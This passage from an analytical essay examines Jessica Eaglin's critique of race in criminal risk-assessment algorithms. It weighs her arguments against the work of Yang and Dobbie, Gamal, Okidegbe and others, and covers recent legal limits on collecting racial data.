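An auditor who trusted these labels would also get the gap between the average scores wrong, finding 20 points instead of 15. Scattered errors would more likely weaken the correction than erase it, but a developer couldn't tell from the labels alone how much the errors had affected it.

Eaglin's evidence about racial labeling comes mainly from research on image databases, including those used for facial analysis, where outsiders sort people into categories such as White, Black, Asian and Indian. It doesn't show how often police or court records are wrong. A court system could investigate by asking defendants how they identify, comparing their answers with the official records, and running the model with each set of labels.

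In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, Fanna Gamal challenges an assumption underlying Yang and Dobbie's method, that researchers can separate race from factors that stand in for it, such as address. Gamal points out that officials have often used those same factors to decide what race someone was. In the late nineteenth century, census takers classified people of mixed Native American and white ancestry partly by whether they lived among white people or Native Americans. When Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the American military, claimed citizenship as a "White person", the question put to the Supreme Court mentioned his caste, blood and birthplace. The Court appealed to common knowledge in deciding that he wasn't white. Gamal argues that it is paradoxical to remove the influence of race from address if address is part of what made someone Black or white.

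A regression can still separate two overlapping factors as long as they don't overlap completely. But Gamal's argument undermines Yang and Dobbie's claim that the result is "race neutral", because their answer depends on which parts of a person's life they count as race and which as something else. Gamal says she isn't arguing against recording race. She writes that any way of recording it will oversimplify, and that people neither can nor should avoid this entirely.

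### Does the debate make race look natural?

Eaglin concludes more broadly that both sides present race as fixed, which makes racial inequality seem natural and beyond remedy. In her account, the colorblind side treats race as something a person can't change, which is why it would be odious to punish anyone for it, while the race-conscious side treats race as obvious enough to observe and write down. She acknowledges that these scholars are careful not to attribute racial differences to biology, but she worries they imply that society can't change, so that the best anyone can do is adjust the formula.

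The word "fixed" is the weak point because it has several meanings here. Even if a person cannot change their race and a clerk can record it, race need not be a fact of nature.

The colorblind side doesn't need to believe that race is unchangeable, either. Courts are also suspicious of laws that classify people by religion, which people can change. John Monahan, whom Eaglin cites, gives a different reason for keeping personal traits out of sentencing: "Blame attaches to what a person has done." Being Black isn't something a person has done, and Monahan's argument would hold even if people could change their race.

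Race-conscious scholars often say outright that racial inequality is created by people rather than natural. Yang and Dobbie attribute the link between race and zip code partly to residential segregation, and suggest that discriminatory policing may help explain the link between race and criminal records. Kim begins with slavery, segregation and unequal policing, and describes algorithms as "entirely human constructs". Mayson wants officials to rethink how they respond to risk in an unequal society.

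Eaglin also relies on racial statistics, such as the difference between Black and white imprisonment rates. Whoever compiled those figures had to put each prisoner into a racial category. She can fairly answer that her article explains where the categories came from and why they matter. But if that explanation keeps her statistics from making race look natural, a similar one should do the same for Yang and Dobbie's.

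Eaglin's claim is easier to defend in a more modest form, which is that researchers may use ready-made racial categories out of habit, whatever they believe about race. In *Race-Conscious Data* (2026), Shirley Lin cites a 2023 study by Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs of how research on algorithmic fairness uses racial categories. According to Lin, such work finds that researchers follow oversimplified legal definitions. This is evidence that researchers are careless about categories, but not that their carelessness affects what the public believes.

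Eaglin is also right that a better formula can distract from the conditions behind the data. In the invented example, the correction lowers the score of a Black defendant with four prior arrests from 40 to 35 percent, but the defendant still has four arrests. If police made some of them because of race, changing the weights won't undo that. But a legislature could use Yang and Dobbie's method to correct the formula and also change the policing.

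### What "color-blind" means

In a footnote to the 2023 article, Eaglin admitted that "colorblind" was a troublesome label and promised to return to it. She did so in *On “Color-blind” and the Algorithm* (Eaglin, 2024), in which an imaginary alien named AJ asks why it matters whether an algorithm "knows" race when everyone in society already does. Eaglin replies that "colorblind" has no settled meaning when people apply it to algorithms.

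AJ then suggests that color-blindness might mean that algorithms or people can't see race. Eaglin answers that algorithms can infer race and that people can see it, even if they sometimes choose not to recognize it. People who are literally blind also know about race, as Osagie Obasogie found in research that Eaglin cites. The metaphor makes race sound like a color that one either sees or doesn't, when it is a set of social meanings that people learn. Eaglin also objects to the idea that color-blindness appeared only after the civil rights movement, because she thinks it wrongly confines white supremacy to a particular period.

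Yang and Dobbie's article illustrates the confusion. They call their averaging method the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm because two defendants who differ only in race get the same score. Eaglin classes it as race-conscious because developers need racial data to build it. Both descriptions are accurate, which suggests that her division into two approaches is too simple. Judges and legislators would find it more useful to know at which step the developers used race and whether it changed how they treated any individual.

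### The courts and the loss of racial data

In June 2023, the month Eaglin's article appeared, the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The case wasn't about algorithms, but Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, argue that the Court's growing commitment to colorblindness threatens even voluntary efforts to make algorithms fairer. They are especially concerned that it threatens developers who compare several models and choose one because it produces smaller racial disparities. Kim had regarded many such choices as nondiscriminatory. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court also narrowed when the Voting Rights Act calls for race-conscious election districts, which Banks and colleagues see as part of the same trend.

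Yang and Dobbie's method is therefore legally riskier than it was in 2020. They can still argue that it treats individuals alike, but a court that objects to any official attention to racial outcomes may not accept that argument.

The federal government has also moved to end some racial record-keeping. In January 2025, President Trump issued an order rolling back federal contractors' equal opportunity duties, including annual reports on the race and gender of their workers. By May 2026, a proposal was under review to rescind the wider system of workforce reports that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The administration has repealed guidance that encouraged schools to collect and analyze racial data on discipline. Lin calls this kind of suppression "race-silencing" and argues that it goes well beyond older demands for colorblind decisions. She notes that *Students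 for Fair Admissions* didn't forbid universities from asking applicants to identify their race voluntarily, or applicants from discussing it.

These measures concern workplaces and schools, not criminal courts. But if Virginia's courts had not recorded race, nobody could have found that judges there gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. Without records of race, the tool in the invented example would still give Black defendants scores 15 points higher on average, but an auditor could not calculate the gap.

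Eaglin doesn't propose to stop recording race, and her theory gives her little reason to, since she thinks people sustain racial hierarchy partly by refusing to see race as political. But her criticism of racial labels would be more useful if she distinguished between recording race to score a defendant and recording it to check the scores afterward. A court that refuses to use race in scoring may still need to record it for those checks. The court could also record whether the defendant or an official supplied each label, which would make the labels easier to question.

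## What the article asks of legal scholars

*Racializing Algorithms* ends with a proposal that other legal scholars write directly about racial assumptions, because Eaglin thinks these could survive a better risk tool, a ban or even the end of imprisonment. The proposal includes no model statute or test for judges to apply.

### Why a ban might not be enough

Eaglin gives no examples of this claim, but two hypothetical cases illustrate it. Suppose a state drops its risk tool because the scores are inaccurate, and sends its judges to training on unconscious bias instead. Lawmakers there still think of racism as a flaw in individual officials. Or suppose a state empties most of its prisons to save money, and voters accept this because they picture the people going home as white and harmless. Nobody has had to give up the idea that Black people are dangerous.

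Eaglin worries about this now because people today can want fewer prisoners without opposing racism. While the prison population was growing, she argues, harsh punishment and the making of racial difference went together. She grants that scholars who take the carceral state perspective clearly resist racism, but her main complaint is that they often fail to spell out what it consists of.

Eaglin calls a legal argument "racially stabilizing" if it leaves racial assumptions in place, and destabilizing if it exposes and unsettles them. By this standard, even an article calling for the abolition of risk tools can be stabilizing. She is right that a tool can be banned without changing people's beliefs, but how often this happens is unclear, and she names no place that gave up a tool and kept the assumptions.

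### Two kinds of article

Eaglin is very critical of attempts to fix the tools, but she does not simply call for abolishing them. She writes that being for or against algorithms is "too simple a response", and she considers two kinds of scholarship equally important. Some scholars can argue for abolition by showing that the tools fail on their own terms and that other practices would change more. Others can propose different ways to use or regulate the tools.

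Eaglin's model is a 2019 article by Dorothy Roberts on prison abolition and the Constitution. Roberts described two approaches: abandoning constitutional law as a way to dismantle prisons, and trying to use the amendments passed after the Civil War to dismantle them. She thought both were worth pursuing.

Law review articles on criminal law usually end with a policy proposal. Eaglin wants authors to go further, and she knows this breaks with custom. For example, an abolitionist who recommends community bail funds might normally stop after showing that they get people out of jail. Eaglin would have the author also explain why the funds don't rely on the racial assumptions that support risk tools, and name the assumption that keeps people from accepting the funds. An author who prefers regulation, perhaps by giving the public more say over a tool's design, would have to explain how racism hinders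 such regulation.

She had already tried something similar in *Debunking the Myth of Democratized Algorithms in Criminal Administration* (2021), a short review for the online journal Jotwell of an article by Ngozi Okidegbe. Okidegbe proposed local commissions with power over bail algorithms, including the power to reject them. The commissions would include Black people with direct experience of incarceration or crime. Okidegbe expected nearly everyone to object. Judges might not want tools built by community members, and reformers might worry about the tools' accuracy. Eaglin replied that this resistance "really makes the point of the paper", and ended by asking why society won't embrace the alternatives.

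The review stops at that question, but the 2023 article requires an answer that involves race. Some of the objections Okidegbe anticipated could have other motives, though. A judge might distrust a tool built by amateurs, whatever the field. Critics of "penal populism" worry that ordinary citizens will demand harsher punishment, which could hurt Black defendants too. To show that racism is what blocks the commissions, a scholar would have to rule out such motives or show that they depend on ideas about race. Eaglin doesn't explain how to do either.

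### How she would rewrite her own work

Eaglin applies her standard to two of her own articles. In *Against Neorehabilitation* (2013), she criticized states for presenting risk tools and similar technical reforms as a new form of rehabilitation. She warned that these reforms could extend surveillance, particularly of poor Black people, and she appealed to what rehabilitation meant before the 1970s. She says that if she wrote the article now, she would examine how racism was connected to the change in meaning. That would be a substantial revision because it would require historical research into why lawmakers gave up the older idea.

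She would change *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017) much less. She would still recommend many of the same legal reforms, but would conclude by explaining that they can't work properly until people confront certain assumptions, such as the belief that an algorithm is not a human practice. She links this to the belief that only something nonhuman can deal with racial inequality.

Eaglin (2021), in *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame*, presented her 2017 article as an example of the critical approach she was recommending, partly because it had questioned the tools' reliance on arrest records. But two years later she wrote that she had failed to engage racism in the article "with any specificity". Scholars are entitled to raise their standards, but if an author can't settle whether her own article meets the standard, other people will have trouble applying it.

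### Looking utopian, or making the tools look respectable

Eaglin sees a danger in each kind of scholarship. Data and cost savings have made criminal justice reform acceptable to politicians of both parties, and risk tools are central to that style of reform. Anyone who wants to abolish them may look utopian, which lets officials ignore the argument.

Scholars who propose regulation face the opposite problem, which is legitimation. Eaglin takes her definition from Carol and Jordan Steiker's 1995 article on the constitutional regulation of the death penalty, where to legitimate something is to give people a false or exaggerated belief that it is justified. A careful proposal for regulating risk tools might do this by leading readers to think the tools are basically sound and need only better rules. Activists have developed a language for demanding change that isn't about data or efficiency,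 and scholars who join the technical debate may strengthen the language the activists are trying to replace.

Eaglin answers with Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1988 article on civil rights law. Some critics on the left had argued that legal rights mostly make an unequal society look fair. Crenshaw partly agreed, but held that rights were neither good nor bad in themselves and that Black people could use them to change their world. They made gains by creating political and ideological crises, for instance by holding the country to promises it was breaking. Eaglin concludes that it isn't enough for Black people to work outside the dominant debate, so scholars should discuss racial assumptions within the debate about algorithms as well.

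The comparison works up to a point. Supporters promised that risk tools would reduce racial bias, and critics can hold them to it, much as protesters held the country to its Constitution. The unequal sentences in Virginia count against that promise. But this argument depends far more on sentencing data than on a theory of race. The comparison is also limited because people can claim a right in court but cannot sue over a racial assumption.

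### Beyond criminal law

Eaglin means her method to apply wherever institutions use new technology. Her 2021 essay is the easiest introduction to this idea. In it, AJ, the alien from her 2024 essay, visits Eaglin's office for the first time and asks what she studies. She has to explain race from the beginning, because people on Earth assume that everyone knows what it is. AJ then asks what the technologies she studies have to do with race.

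Eaglin, citing the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, describes a "techno-correctionist" tendency in scholarship on law and technology. Scholars with this tendency concentrate on fixing a device and treat law as a way to regulate it once it exists. Eaglin objects that law helped create the problems the device is supposed to solve.

One of Eaglin's examples is Ajunwa's work on automated hiring. Employers adopted hiring software partly to avoid human bias, but the software was biased too. Ajunwa traced some of the bias to employment law, which defers heavily to employers and lets them reject applicants for poor "cultural fit". Eaglin's other example is Monica Bell's work on police districts. Departments often use algorithms to draw district boundaries and treat this as a technical task. But districts that follow the lines of a segregated city affect how officers treat each neighborhood. Bell argues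 that cities could instead draw them to reduce segregation.

These examples support Eaglin's approach better than her rewritten conclusions do. Each identifies a rule or practice that a court, legislature or police department could change. Neither Ajunwa nor Bell needs to show that the debate about the technology makes race look natural.

In *Opening the Black Box* (2025), Eaglin asks why the debate about race and algorithms became so prominent in criminal law, when the algorithms used by lenders and employers also had critics. She points to the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, on August 9, 2014. Pictures of police with tear gas and armored vehicles made people less inclined to assume that technology improves criminal justice. The protests also helped bring structural explanations of racism, and criticism of local jails, into ordinary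 political discussion.

Eaglin is careful not to say that Ferguson caused the debate, and the dates in her essay support that caution. Attorney General Eric Holder criticized sentencing algorithms in a speech on August 1, eight days before Brown's death.

A "black box" usually means a system whose workings are hidden. Eaglin suggests that people's shared assumptions about society are a second kind of black box and need examining just as much. She also worries that the debate is stagnating. Scholars tend to study one technology at a time and look for what makes it exceptional, whereas activists see tasers, algorithms and electronic monitors as parts of the same thing. She thinks these technologies may all make existing social arrangements seem normal, and she urges scholars to study them together.

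That would be useful because it could test her theory, though she doesn't mention this. If risk tools spread because people believe that a machine can correct prejudice, then electronic monitors, which can't do much about a judge's prejudice, should have won support less easily. If monitors spread just as easily, another explanation, such as cost, becomes more plausible.

### How other scholars have used the article

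Little criticism of the article has been published. None of the scholars whose work Eaglin criticizes appears to have replied at length in print. The clearest responses come from Okidegbe and Fanna Gamal. Both are sympathetic to Eaglin, and she thanks them for their help with the article.

Okidegbe (2023) used Eaglin's article in *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms* when discussing *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a 1987 Supreme Court case. Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia, had offered statistics showing racial disparities in the state's death sentences. The Court ruled against him because he hadn't proved intentional discrimination. That requirement makes it almost impossible to challenge a risk tool, since the state can say it adopted the tool to reduce racial bias.

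Okidegbe was reviewing law professor Mario Barnes's rewrite of the opinion, which used critical race theory. In Barnes's version, statistics can be enough to prove intent. If a state has a history of explicit discrimination and a racial disparity today, the court presumes that the discrimination is purposeful, even if unconscious. The state must then justify its system under the strictest constitutional test. Okidegbe argues that most or all states would fail to justify their present risk tools.

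In a footnote, Okidegbe reads Eaglin as implying that courts may be wrong to look for intent, because risk tools reinforce an understanding of racism that makes it seem natural. Okidegbe is "very sympathetic" to this, but keeps Barnes's wider version of intent as an incomplete starting point. That seems sensible, since Barnes gives judges steps to follow, while Eaglin gives a reason to doubt the test without offering another. But his steps begin with a count of outcomes by race, so they rely on the ready-made categories that Eaglin wants scholars to question.

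In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, Gamal makes a related argument about a 2022 settlement between the Justice Department and Meta over housing ads. Meta agreed to compare the people who saw an ad with everyone eligible to see it, and to adjust the ad's delivery if the two groups differed too much. Because the company says it doesn't collect users' race, it estimates race from names and locations. The settlement left Meta and the government to negotiate how much difference to remove. Gamal objects that a company accused of civil rights violations is designing and running the remedy, and that Meta can still sort people into new groups with unequal access to housing, jobs and credit. She cites Eaglin on the problem of how developers obtain racial labels, but regulators could act on her complaint about who gets to decide.

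### What the proposal leaves out

"Racializing Algorithms" offers no help to judges deciding whether to look at a risk score or to legislators drafting bail laws. Eaglin admits that readers who want a legal fix may be dissatisfied. This is less serious than it sounds, because she expects other scholars to keep proposing reforms. A more serious problem is that she can't say whether the additional analysis would make those reforms more likely to succeed.

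There is some evidence that legal scholarship can reach officials. In 2015 Pennsylvania's sentencing commission studied what would happen if it removed demographic factors from its risk scale, and Eaglin notes that it cited Sonja Starr's work as a reason for its interest. But Starr had specifically claimed that using such factors was unconstitutional, and the commission could see what acting on that claim would involve. An article that ends by naming a racial assumption gives a commission much less guidance about what to do.

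It is also unclear how an author could show that a proposal is free of racial assumptions, since a determined reader can find one almost anywhere. Eaglin could make the standard more reliable by listing the beliefs she has in mind and the kind of sentence that would count as expressing each. Two people could then read the same articles independently and see whether they agree.

Eaglin might answer that all this asks too much of her. She says she aims to change the questions legal scholars ask, and that it is enough if doing so disturbs people's complacency about racism. The proposal is valuable for that purpose. Scholars who recommend an alternative to risk tools should ask why nobody has adopted it, and many don't. But they shouldn't assume from the start that the answer is racism. If a county turned down a community bail fund, the record of the hearing might reveal assumptions about which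 defendants deserve help. It might also show that the county was short of money, or that bail bond companies had lobbied against the fund.
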